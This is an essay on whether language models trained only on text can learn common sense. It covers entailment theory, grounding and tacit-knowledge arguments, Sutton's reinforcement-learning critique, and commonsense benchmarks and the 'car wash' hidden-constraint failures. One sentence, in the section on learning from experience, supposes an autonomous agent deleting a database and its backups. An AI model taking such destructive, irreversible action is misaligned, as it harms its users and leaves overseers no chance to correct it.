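The situations never appear in the text, but comparing two frequencies shows how the truth of one sentence depends on the truth of another.

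Real people obviously don't talk like this. The researchers proved a similar result for more realistic speakers, who try to be informative and brief and never tell listeners what they already know:

x entails y if and only if p(xy)/p(x$) = p(yy)/p(y$)

Here $ marks the end of a text. Roughly, the equation holds when saying y after x is as redundant as saying y twice. But estimating these probabilities by counting takes a huge amount of text. For four-word sentences, the estimate was about 10¹⁰ sentences, around the size of GPT-3's training data. For ten-word sentences, it was 10¹⁷, ten million times as many. A model would therefore have to generalise from more common sentences.

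Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. The models' probabilities separated entailed sentences from others well above chance, and on the broad datasets, models that predicted text better also did better on the test. In theory, entailed sentences should be unusually improbable because they are redundant, but the models mostly gave them higher probabilities. The researchers think the theory underestimates how often people repeat themselves. By their count, the preceding sentences entailed 0.24% of sentences in Wikipedia and 1.88% in a collection of news articles, compared with at most about 0.001% for speakers who avoid redundancy. So real models do learn something about what follows from what, though not in the way the proof describes.

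An earlier paper, *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021), seems to support the sceptics. It considers a learner that can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, much as tests in computer code reveal what a program should output. If each expression keeps the same value in every context, the learner can reproduce the language's meanings after a finite number of questions. But the paper also describes a set of programs that check whether a number n is smaller than a secret number, which may be infinite. However many values of n the learner asks about, it may be unable to tell whether the secret number is infinite or just larger than all of them.

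The researchers expect a similar result to hold for natural languages, but say they haven't proved it. The example also seems to depend less on the evidence being text than on it being finite. A learner that ran the program itself would get the same yes-or-no answers and be equally stuck, unless somebody told it the number.

All three papers concern relations between sentences, which a learner can master without connecting the word "cat" to any cat. Bender and Koller could accept all of these results and still hold to their coconut argument. But a lot of everyday reasoning consists of working out what follows from what, and the evidence on that kind of reasoning favours their opponents.

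If the grounding argument is right, a model trained only on text should do badly at matching words to objects in an unfamiliar scene, and captioned pictures or a few labelled examples should help more than extra text. Harnad's recent position is harder to test. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he admits that ChatGPT's abilities surprised him but denies that it understands, partly because it lacks a direct connection between words and things through senses and movement, and partly because understanding feels like something and he thinks ChatGPT feels nothing. He distinguishes a Turing test of conversation from one that also requires a robot's ability to deal with the world. Failing the robotic test would be good evidence of missing common sense, but an absence of feeling, even if he is right about it, doesn't predict any particular mistake.

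### Skills that people cannot put into words

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in the 1950s and 1960s that people know more than they can tell. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and physics gives a formula for how sharply to turn at a given speed and lean. Hardly any cyclists know the formula, and knowing it wouldn't keep a beginner upright. Philosophers call know-how that people can't fully put into words tacit knowledge. It is a separate problem from reporting bias, people's tendency to leave the obvious unsaid, because people could write down the obvious if they wanted to.

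The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used a similar idea against AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that everyday competence is not a collection of facts, because anyone who tries to write it down needs rules for when each fact matters, then rules for applying those rules, and so on without end. He and his brother Stuart later described how a learner driver changes gear at the speeds an instructor recommends, while an experienced driver does so by sound and feel.

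This was a good criticism of Cyc, the project to write down everyday facts by hand. It is less effective against language models, which learn from examples without being given the rules. Most English speakers can't explain why "a big red ball" sounds better than "a red big ball", yet models learn the right order. Text can therefore contain tacit knowledge if using that knowledge leaves a written trace. For example, a letter can show its writer's tact even if the writer couldn't explain how to be tactful. But riding a bicycle leaves no written record of how the cyclist's hands press on the handlebars.

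Dreyfus saw that neural networks changed the argument. In a new edition in 1992, he argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and emotions and had a similar body that could be injured in similar ways. This claim is much stronger than Polanyi's, and the success of models at language counts against at least its broadest version.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist of science Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found none that had succeeded using written sources alone. The successful ones had contact with people who already had a working laser, and even those people did not always know which details mattered. This supports the idea of tacit skill, although a model has read far more than any of these laboratories had.

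But Collins also showed how much people can learn without practising. He separates contributory expertise, the ability to do the work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it as practitioners do. He had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists without doing their research himself. In a test published in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same seven questions, and nine other physicists in the field tried to tell which was the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two chose Collins.

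Collins concedes a great deal here to the view that text is enough. If he can discuss gravitational-wave detectors convincingly without having built one, a model could plausibly give good advice about wet glasses without having hands. Many of the things people ask chatbots to do need nothing more. But he learned the physicists' language by talking with them, not by reading their papers, and he thinks a machine would likewise need to take part in a society's conversations. Language models have read a great many conversations, which might be a good substitute for taking part in them, but his case can't show that it is.

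If the tacit-skill argument is right, a text-trained model should be better at explaining physical tasks than at guiding a robot through them. It should be able to explain how to carry six wet glasses in a way that an experienced waiter would accept, but a robot that relies on it should drop some. More text should barely narrow this gap, whereas practice should narrow it quickly. A robot that handled unfamiliar objects well on the first attempt, with no training on physical movement, would be strong evidence against the argument.

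### Whether a text predictor can make a mistake

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects to language models for a different reason, which he explained in a September 2025 interview with Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so the learner can compare what it expected with what it got. Sutton argued that a language model has no goal, and therefore "There's no right thing to say." In his view, it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. It will guess how a user is likely to respond if asked, but it does not change when the user responds differently.

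Patel replied that the model does have a goal, predicting the next token, and that training updates it when it is surprised. This is literally true of pretraining, which assigns an error to every prediction:

loss = −log p(actual next token)

If a model gives "shattered" a probability of 50% and the next word is "shattered", the loss is about 0.7. If the model gives it a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6. This feedback is more informative than Turing's punishments because it includes the correct word every time.

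Sutton was not persuaded. He said that predicting tokens isn't a substantive goal because it doesn't influence which tokens come next. He accepts prediction itself, and in slides hosted by the Deep RL Course he equates knowing with predicting experience. But he objects that the tokens come from what people wrote rather than from what happened after the model acted.

He overstates the case when he says that a language model has no ground truth. Much of the text reports what happened, so a wrong prediction is often a mistake about the world. But pretraining never shows a model the results of its own actions. This can matter a lot for an agent, because records of competent people's actions contain few of the unusual situations that the agent's own errors will lead to.

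Sutton's argument also applies most directly to base models, since reinforcement learning in post-training supplies a goal. When Patel pointed to the models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton answered that mathematics is different, because a system can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world.

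### Learning from one's own experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that even reinforcement learning often uses the wrong kind of reward. For example, an expert might score a cake recipe by reading it, before anyone has tasted the cake. They call this human prejudgement and think it limits what an agent can discover, because the agent gets no credit for a good idea that the expert fails to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure results, such as exam marks, a user's heart rate, or someone's opinion after eating the cake.

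They warn that without such contact with reality, an agent becomes an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical problems in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by making predictions and running experiments.

This is a serious argument about discovering new things, but it applies less to common sense, which by definition is what ordinary adults already know. Silver and Sutton accept that imitation is enough to reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level". Sutton made a more relevant point in the interview when he said that the world is too big for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance, so a new employee has to learn what particular clients like and how the particular company works. Much everyday common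 sense is also local, such as knowing that the handle of the blue jug in someone's kitchen comes off, which no book mentions.

Silver and Sutton also think that learning from experience could make agents safer. An agent might notice that it is causing distress and change its behaviour, and people could correct a badly chosen reward before it did great harm. They don't claim this guarantees safety, and they acknowledge that autonomous agents give people fewer chances to intervene. The proposal depends on having time for correction, and there may be none once an agent has deleted a database and its backups.

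The best reply to the argument from experience is Patel's, which accepts most of it. He suggested that pretraining could give a model reasonable ways to approach problems, so that it sometimes succeeds and later training has something to reward. Sutton rejected this because he thinks prior knowledge must be about some truth, which a text predictor lacks. That seems wrong, because a guidebook can help a traveller whose goals its author never knew, and the traveller can find out on arrival whether it was accurate.

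History partly supports Sutton's argument that methods built on human knowledge have repeatedly lost to methods that learn from experience and use more computing power. AlphaZero, for example, improved on the Go program AlphaGo without using human games. But Go has exact rules, and a program can lose millions of games without doing any damage. Even in formal mathematics, Silver and Sutton's own example of learning from experience started with human help. AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, trained on about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more. Gan and Isola's random search likewise worked only when it started from a large enough pretrained model.

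### Imitation and exploration

Sutton and Patel also disagreed about how children learn. Patel thought they begin largely by imitating others. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on seal hunting in the Arctic, which involves so many steps that nobody could work them all out alone and each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton pointed to babies who wave their hands and move their eyes with no example to follow. He accepted Henrich's account but considered imitation a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with squirrels.

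Some evidence doesn't fully fit either description. Bender and Koller cite an experiment in which babies from English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. The babies learned from another person, as Patel would expect, but hearing the language alone was not enough.

The psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik made a related argument in 2023. They compared language models to writing, printing and libraries, which pass on what people have already found out. Children learn from other people too, but they also explore. Given an unfamiliar machine that lights up when certain blocks are placed on it, and nobody to imitate, they try different blocks and work out which ones matter. Yiu and her colleagues did not claim that models would always be limited in this way, and their title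 included the word "yet" when describing what models could not do.

If the argument from consequences is right, text-trained models should do well in situations like those people have written about, but badly when they have to run a test to find the answer, such as which of six unlabelled switches controls the boiler. They should also tend to repeat an action after it has failed, unless later training rewarded them for changing course. Patel says that models already abandon bad approaches to mathematical problems partway through, with no change to their parameters. If they also do this when the evidence of failure comes from the world rather than from their own reasoning, Sutton is wrong that nothing can surprise them.

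## What scores on commonsense benchmarks show

Researchers have mostly tested machines' common sense with short written questions that adults find easy. A program picks one of two to six answers, and its score is the share of questions it gets right. Early language models did badly on all the well-known tests, but later ones caught up with people on most of them within a few years. This is some of the best evidence that text contains much everyday knowledge, although shortcuts and leaked questions have inflated some of the scores.

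### The questions

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed Winograd schemas in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. He named them after Terry Winograd, who had published a similar pair of sentences in 1972. A typical one is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", and the program has to say what "it" refers to. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so Levesque expected that a program would need to know something about putting objects into containers.

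Experts wrote these sentences by hand, and the standard collection has only 273. For WinoGrande (2019), Sakaguchi and colleagues had crowd workers write about 44,000 similar problems. In one, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time to get ready for school.

HellaSwag (2019), by Zellers and colleagues, tests whether a program can pick the likely continuation of an everyday scene. In one item, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is running around to avoid a bath. The right ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. In one of the three wrong endings, she gets into a bathtub with the dog. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers kept the ones that fooled another model but not people.

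Social IQA (2019), by Sap and colleagues, tests reasoning about people's motives and reactions. In one question, Alex has just made food and spilled it on the floor, and the program has to choose whether she will want to taste it, mop up or run around in the mess. PIQA (2020), by Bisk and colleagues, covers physical know-how. One question is how to separate an egg yolk from the white with a plastic bottle. The right answer is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and let go, so that suction lifts the yolk, and the wrong answer is to keep pushing.

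### How models caught up

In the first public contest based on Winograd schemas, in 2016, the best program got 58% right. Three years later, a model Sakaguchi and colleagues trained on WinoGrande got 90% of the original schemas right, a little below most estimates of human accuracy. The table gives rounded scores for the other four tests. Its last column gives the scores of Unicorn, a model Lourie and colleagues (2021) trained on several commonsense tests together.

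| Test | Guessing | Best model at release | People | Unicorn, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 50% | 79% | 94% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 47% | 96% | 94% |
| Social IQA | 33% | 65% | 84% | 83% |
| PIQA | 50% | 77% | 95% | 90% |

Unicorn had nearly matched the human score on Social IQA. Google's ST-MoE passed the human score on WinoGrande in 2022, and GPT-4 came within half a point of the human score on HellaSwag in March 2023. It is harder to say when models caught up with humans on PIQA, partly because OpenAI did not report a PIQA score for GPT-4.

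Unicorn and ST-MoE had trained on thousands of questions from these same tests, with the right answers marked, so some of their success came from practice. GPT-4's result is better evidence about pretraining. OpenAI gave the base model only ten solved examples in the prompt, and it got 95.3% on HellaSwag. Unless it relied on shortcuts or had seen the questions before, it must have gained the necessary knowledge from pretraining. The same base model got 87.5% on WinoGrande, clearly below the human score, so pretraining alone had not yet matched people on every test.

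### Shortcuts and leaked questions

Some questions contain an artifact, an accidental clue that gives away the answer. Sakaguchi and colleagues give the example of a question that says lions ate zebras because "they" are predators and asks who "they" are. A program can answer correctly because "lions" and "predators" often occur together, without considering who ate whom. The researchers used an algorithm to remove many such questions from WinoGrande.

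HellaSwag has a different weakness. A rather poor language model wrote the wrong endings, so some of them are ungrammatical or make little sense. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) hid the beginning of each scene or replaced it with meaningless Latin, and more than 65% of the models' choices stayed the same. This is a flaw in a test of how scenes continue, but it doesn't quite show that the models lacked common sense. Some common sense, such as knowing that people rarely bathe with their dogs, helps a model choose an ending even without the beginning.

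The answer keys are also imperfect. Palta and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate how plausible each answer was on a sample of questions from Social IQA and a similar test. The highest-rated answer differed from the official one more than a fifth of the time, so a perfect score on such questions would not necessarily show better common sense.

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. When OpenAI's researchers published GPT-3 in 2020, they reported finding 132 of the 273 Winograd schemas in its training data. Leaving out the questions that their check flagged lowered GPT-3's score by only 2.6 points. On PIQA, the check flagged 29% of the questions, and the score fell by about 3 points without them. A much smaller model, with far less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the researchers suspected that the flagged questions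 were easier. Contamination therefore seems to have had a modest effect in 2020. The effect could easily be larger for later models, which trained on web pages published after the tests came out, but outsiders can rarely check.

### The Alice in Wonderland problem

One way around contamination is to change a question slightly and see whether the model still gets it right. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, did this with a family puzzle they named the Alice in Wonderland problem. Suppose Alice has three brothers and two sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is his sister too. If Alice has M sisters, each of her brothers has M + 1, however many brothers there are.

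The researchers wrote four versions that differed only in these two numbers, both seven or lower, and gave each version to each model at least 30 times. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. Averaged over all four, GPT-4o got 59% right, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models scored below 40%, and some never gave a correct answer. Accuracy still varied widely between versions when the models were asked to think carefully.

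A control experiment used the same family but changed the question to how many girls there are in total. The answer is again M + 1, and models that had almost always failed the original puzzle did well. They could evidently work out that Alice is a girl and add one, but they often failed to count her among her brother's sisters. Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for this, because a model that didn't know a girl is her brother's sister should fail whatever the numbers are. GPT-4 seems to have had the knowledge but used it unreliably.

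The puzzle also shows how hard contamination is to prove. Nezhurina and colleagues made it public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, solved nearly all versions of the original but did badly on a closely related puzzle, then unpublished, about Alice and her brother Bob. To test whether leaked questions could cause this pattern, the researchers trained a small Llama model on examples of the original puzzle. Its score on the original rose from near zero to near perfect, but it still failed the version with Bob. Leakage could therefore produce the pattern, but whether it did so in Claude's case is uncertain, especially as the puzzle had been public for only about a month.

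Reasoning models, which learn in post-training to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, did better on average, but many models' scores still varied widely on a version of the puzzle about friends instead of siblings. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on MATH-500, a test of advanced school mathematics, but 59% on the friends puzzle. One smaller model trained on R1's written reasoning scored 94% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the puzzle. Scores varied about as much in models trained with RL as in models that had only imitated written reasoning, so RL did not reliably fix the problem. But OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on the harder versions of the puzzle, and their scores varied little. The researchers could not rule out that these two models had seen similar puzzles in training.

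In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested models on 544 easy prompts they had written, grouped into families of one original question and three close variants (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). The five best models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants. The best score on this stricter measure was 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes that score to GPT-6.2 Astra.

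These models are far more consistent than GPT-4 was on the problem about Alice's brothers. The drop also overstates how often they fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five recent models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Across all 18 models they tested, 73% of the wrong answers were to questions about pictures, such as counting the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. Only 16 of the 544 prompts are about common sense and physical reasoning, too few to support strong conclusions about either.

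### Whether the scores predict anything else

A test of common sense should help predict how well a model does on other tasks that need it. Gevers and Daelemans (2026) checked this for WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and PIQA in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They tested 23 open models from six families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on the four benchmarks and on a revised version of each. Two revisions leave out faulty questions, and the other two reword the originals. The models then did eight further tasks, such as recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests, following what a character falsely believes, and judging whether a sequence of physical actions is possible.

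The models did not write any answers. For each option y, the researchers calculated how probable the model found its words, averaged over the length of the option so that long answers had no disadvantage:

score(y) = (1/n) × [log p(token 1) + … + log p(token n)]

Each token's probability depends on the question and the preceding tokens, and the option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Some tasks reuse the same few labels, and a model may score one of them highly whatever the question. For these tasks, the researchers subtracted from each label's score the score it gets when "N/A" replaces the question.

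Benchmark scores consistently predicted performance well on just two of the eight tasks, the ones about false beliefs and physical plausibility. On average, only about one of the three best models on a benchmark was also among the three best at a task, and a model's rank differed between the two by six places out of 23. Several correlations were negative for the task of working out what a speaker implies. Matching a benchmark's subject to the task didn't help much either. The test of social knowledge, for instance, was not reliably better than the other benchmarks at predicting performance on social tasks.

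Correlations like these can also arise because bigger and better models do better at everything. The researchers therefore included tests that have little to do with common sense. One of these, which covered abstract algebra, formal logic and college mathematics, also predicted performance on false beliefs. Once they controlled for model size, family and these other tests, no correlation between a benchmark and a task remained statistically significant. With only 23 models, this analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

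Another check was more favourable to the benchmarks. The researchers fitted a prediction to five families of models, applied it to the sixth, and measured its quality with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average score. With only model size and the unrelated tests, R² for accuracy on false beliefs was about −0.28, which is worse than predicting the average. Adding the commonsense scores raised it to 0.48. For physical plausibility, it rose from 0.04 to 0.45. The gain was smaller but consistent for presuppositions, the unstated assumptions behind a sentence, and inconsistent or absent for the other tasks.

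The revised benchmarks predicted performance on the tasks no better than the originals did. Three of them ranked the models in much the same order as the originals. The exception was WinoWhat, a reworded WinoGrande, which was much worse at predicting performance on false beliefs. Its correlation was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande.

None of the 23 models was a frontier model. Most came out in 2024 or earlier, and some of the task sets were tiny, with 31 questions in the smallest. The study also concerns differences between models, not how much common sense each one has. If every good model correctly answers a question about whether dropped glasses break, that question can't predict which of them will be best at sarcasm, even though they all have that piece of common sense. Gevers and Daelemans do show that a few extra points on HellaSwag are poor grounds for saying one model has more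 common sense than another.

### SimpleBench and its nine people

As models approached human scores on the older tests, a small team wrote SimpleBench, which was meant to be easy for people and hard for models. It has 213 questions with six options each, and many are trick questions. In one, someone puts ice cubes into a pan where an egg is frying, and the test-taker must say how many whole cubes are there at the end. The realistic answer is none, because the cubes have melted, though the question includes numbers for calculating how many went in. The team keeps most of the questions private to limit contamination.

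GPT-4o scored 17.8% on SimpleBench, about what guessing would give. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from September 2024, got 41.7%, and by November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 76.4%. In June 2026, Doroshenko's newsletter, which follows AI leaderboards, listed Claude Fable 5 as the new leader with 81.9%. People score 83.7%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) describes a copy of the leaderboard from 8 September 2026 in which two models had passed the human score, Claude Fable 5.1 with 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro with 86.5%. The SimpleBench website's subtitle used to be "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models", but by late November the team had crossed out "Still Surpasses".

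The date when models overtook people isn't very meaningful, because the human score comes from only nine people. According to Tabbit, each of them answered 25 random questions, which makes 225 answers, or about one for each question. Even if all nine were equally good, chance alone would give a margin of error of about five points either way, and both 81.9% and 86.6% fall within it. The nine were native English speakers with at least school-level mathematics, so they may not be typical of adults. The team's first estimate, in SimpleBench's *Simple Bench*, was that people could get 90% or more. The data support the claim that the best models now do about as well as an educated adult on these questions, but not a claim about who is ahead.

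The rise from 18% to above 80% is much too large for this kind of error to explain. It is harder to tell how much of the rise came from pretraining, because the leaderboard lists finished models. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 allow a rough comparison, because they share the same pretraining but R1 had much more training in reasoning, including a lot of RL. V3 scored 18.9% and R1 scored 30.9%. The additional post-training clearly helped R1 answer everyday questions, although V3 may already have learned facts such as that ice melts in a hot pan.

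### Choosing an answer and thinking of one

The scores strongly support the view that text is enough for the knowledge these tests cover. Artifacts and contamination can account for some of the points, but hardly for success on so many different tests, including one with private questions. The tests are biased in that view's favour, though. Bisk and colleagues based PIQA on a website of do-it-yourself instructions, and HellaSwag's scenes come from how-to articles and video captions. Knowledge that people never bother to write down is likely to be missing from both the tests and the training data.

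Multiple-choice questions also help the model by listing the possible answers. Hardly anyone would think of using a plastic bottle to separate an egg, but once both methods are on the page, it is fairly easy to see which one would work. SimpleBench's standard instructions, reproduced on Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, also tell the model that it is an expert at reasoning and will "always pick the most realistic answer". People who ask for everyday advice seldom add this reminder. They also don't list the possible answers or mention the one fact that matters. The car wash question is difficult for some models because it leaves that fact out.

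A wrong answer in these tests also has no consequences for the model, which never has to detect that its first attempt has failed and try another. Someone who has picked the right instructions for separating an egg with a bottle still has to find out how hard to squeeze the bottle, and may break a few yolks first.

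## The car wash question: failing to use knowledge the model has

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four told him to walk, and the exchange went viral. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. That requirement is a hidden constraint, an unstated condition that decides the right answer. Hidden constraints are common in everyday advice. For example, the nearest pharmacy may be unable to fill a prescription, and the cheapest copy shop may be unable to certify a document.

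Models trained on much of the internet have very likely learned that a car wash washes the cars people bring to it, so the question is a good test of whether a model uses that knowledge when nothing in the wording points to it.

### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models through Opper's gateway, which gives developers access to many models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and explain its choice. On a single attempt, 42 wrongly chose walking. Over ten attempts, five models were right every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three of Google's Gemini models) and 15 were right sometimes. The other 33, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were never right. The models that chose walking mostly explained that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel.

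Some explanations were odder. Sonnet 4.5 noted that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, and then chose walking. Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose driving in four of its ten attempts, but its only reason was that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. Counting only the answers would have credited it with common sense in those four attempts.

Wunderlich also had the company Rapidata ask 10,000 people, and 71.5% of them chose driving. Only seven of the 53 models did better, but the figure is still surprisingly low. If everyone who paid attention chose driving and everyone else picked at random, 57% of the participants must have picked at random. That is possible in a quick poll with two buttons, but some people probably read the question and thought of the distance first, though they surely know that the car needs to be at the car wash.

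### Why a model might say walk

The models that fail may lack the physical knowledge, which would support the sceptics who think text leaves such things out. Wunderlich writes that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that never chose driving, although elsewhere he attributes the failures to a rule of thumb about short distances.

A rival explanation is based on that rule of thumb. People who ask whether to walk or drive usually care about distance, so short distances are strongly associated with walking in text. A model could have learned that the car must be at the car wash and still give more weight to the 50-metre distance.

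Others blame the question. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes complaints on social media that the prompt contains too little information. The car might already be at the car wash, for instance. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking there and then driving the car through, which makes sense only in that case. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, considers such challenges a test of whether a model can work out what a user intends. The best reply to the complaints, made in *The Car Wash Test*, is that people fill such gaps with ordinary assumptions. Unless told otherwise, they assume the car runs and is with its owner. The models' explanations also count against ambiguity, since they discuss saving fuel, which would hardly matter if the car were already at the car wash.

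Chris Hay, also of IBM, said that the failing models were typically small ones or ones with "thinking" switched off. This is only partly right, because one of Wunderlich's five reliable models, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, is small, and extra reasoning has helped only modestly on similar questions.

### Stating the goal first

If a model lacks a piece of knowledge, a prompt that supplies no facts shouldn't help it much. Jo (2026) tested this in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 metres away, 20 times with each prompt. With no instructions, the model never recommended driving, and telling it to act as an expert adviser made no difference. When the prompt also told it to set out the situation, task, action and result in that order, it recommended driving 17 times out of 20.

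All 17 successful answers described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while the three failures described it in terms of the person. Jo's explanation is that once the model has written a goal that mentions the car, "drive" becomes a natural continuation.

In another version, Jo's prompt left out the four steps and instead said that the user was at home and her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway. These facts remove most of the ambiguity, yet the model recommended driving in only six of 20 attempts. Combining the facts with the four steps raised the number to 19.

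These results are strong evidence that Sonnet 4.5, at least, had the knowledge it needed. It was one of the 33 models that never got Wunderlich's question right, yet it could reach the correct answer. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model also corrected itself in 19 of the 20 cases without instructions, though that question gives away much of the answer.

The same four steps didn't work reliably in a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo tried them on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a ten-line prompt, the model was right in all 100 attempts. Jo then added the steps to the prompt of a commercial interview-coaching product, which was more than 60 lines long. The model was right in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and six of 20 with another.

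Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer before it reasons. In one informal trial, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, wrote that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving, so a reader in a hurry might have seen only the wrong answer.

However, the long prompt differed in more than length, since it also cast the model as a candidate in a job interview and asked for answers of 30 to 60 words. Jo didn't give Sonnet 4.6 the bare question, so some or all of its perfect score may be due to the newer model rather than the four steps. Both studies used a single question and models from one company.

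### Other questions with the same structure

The failure extends beyond car washes. *BrainBench* includes questions about whether to walk or drive to return a rental car across the street, and whether to walk or sail to a dock that repairs boats. Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 40% on this category of questions, and GPT-4o got 0%. Extended reasoning added only about three points across the whole benchmark and lowered scores in some categories. But each category has only five questions, and the benchmark has no formal human baseline. Its conclusion that models have the relevant knowledge but fail to activate it is an interpretation of the errors, because the benchmark doesn't test that knowledge separately.

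Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. They use the term salience bias for the tendency to attend to prominent but irrelevant details, especially numbers, and overlook what a task requires. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out. One asks how many trips a worker needs to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an ordinary funnel, at up to 8 kilograms a trip. A model that divides 300 by 8 and plans 38 trips fails, because the sand would run out of the bottom. To succeed, a model has to point out the problem and decline to calculate.

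Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 12 models, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight of the models scored below 30%. Models tended to score lower on requests that contained more numbers. These percentages are weak evidence of how the models perform in ordinary use, since Wu and colleagues kept rewriting requests and selected those that strong models failed.

Some responses mentioned the problem and then carried out the task anyway. Wu and colleagues took these cases from four models, removed the story and the numbers, and asked directly whether the underlying action was possible. The models then answered correctly in more than 90% of the cases. The researchers conclude that models have the knowledge but suppress it. This result is hardly surprising, though, because the models had already mentioned the problem in these cases. It is less clear whether models had the knowledge when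 they never raised any objection, which happened on 31% of the requests with Opus 4.7 and 60% with DeepSeek-R1. The researchers didn't ask the direct question after those failures.

They also found that a short instruction to check first whether the task was possible raised two models' scores by 29 and 31 points. The instruction may have helped the models notice real obstacles, which would make this another failure that a prompt can mostly fix. But it may just have made them object more often. Every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

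### Taking the constraint away

Wunderlich's test has the same weakness, because a model that always recommends driving would pass it. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by asking each question in two versions: an active version, where the hidden constraint applies, and a removed version, where a small change lifts it. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can leave the car at home. A model that still recommends driving probably didn't base its answer on where the car needs to be.

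Let p_A be the probability that a model chooses the action the constraint requires, such as driving, in the active version. Let p_R be the probability that it chooses the same action in the removed version, where it is the wrong choice. The model's selectivity is the difference:

S = p_A − p_R

Its balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on the two versions:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [p_A + (1 − p_R)] = (1 + S)/2

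A model that always says "drive" has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1. It would score 100% on an ordinary test, but its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as random guessing. GPT-5.4 had p_A = 0.92 and p_R = 0.31, so its selectivity was 0.61 and its balanced accuracy was 0.805. The people who checked the questions chose the required action 96% of the time when the constraint applied and 10% of the time when it didn't, for a selectivity of about 0.87.

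For their main benchmark, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions, with the two versions in each pair differing in length by at most two words. One pair differs only in whether the object is a lamp or a couch, which is too heavy to carry. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the right action for both versions. Ten models then answered every question seven times in July 2026. The table shows some of the results, which the researchers calculated before rounding.

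| | Constraint applies (p_A) | Constraint removed (p_R) | Selectivity (S) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says drive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.500 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.705 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.805 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.908 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.938 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.933 |

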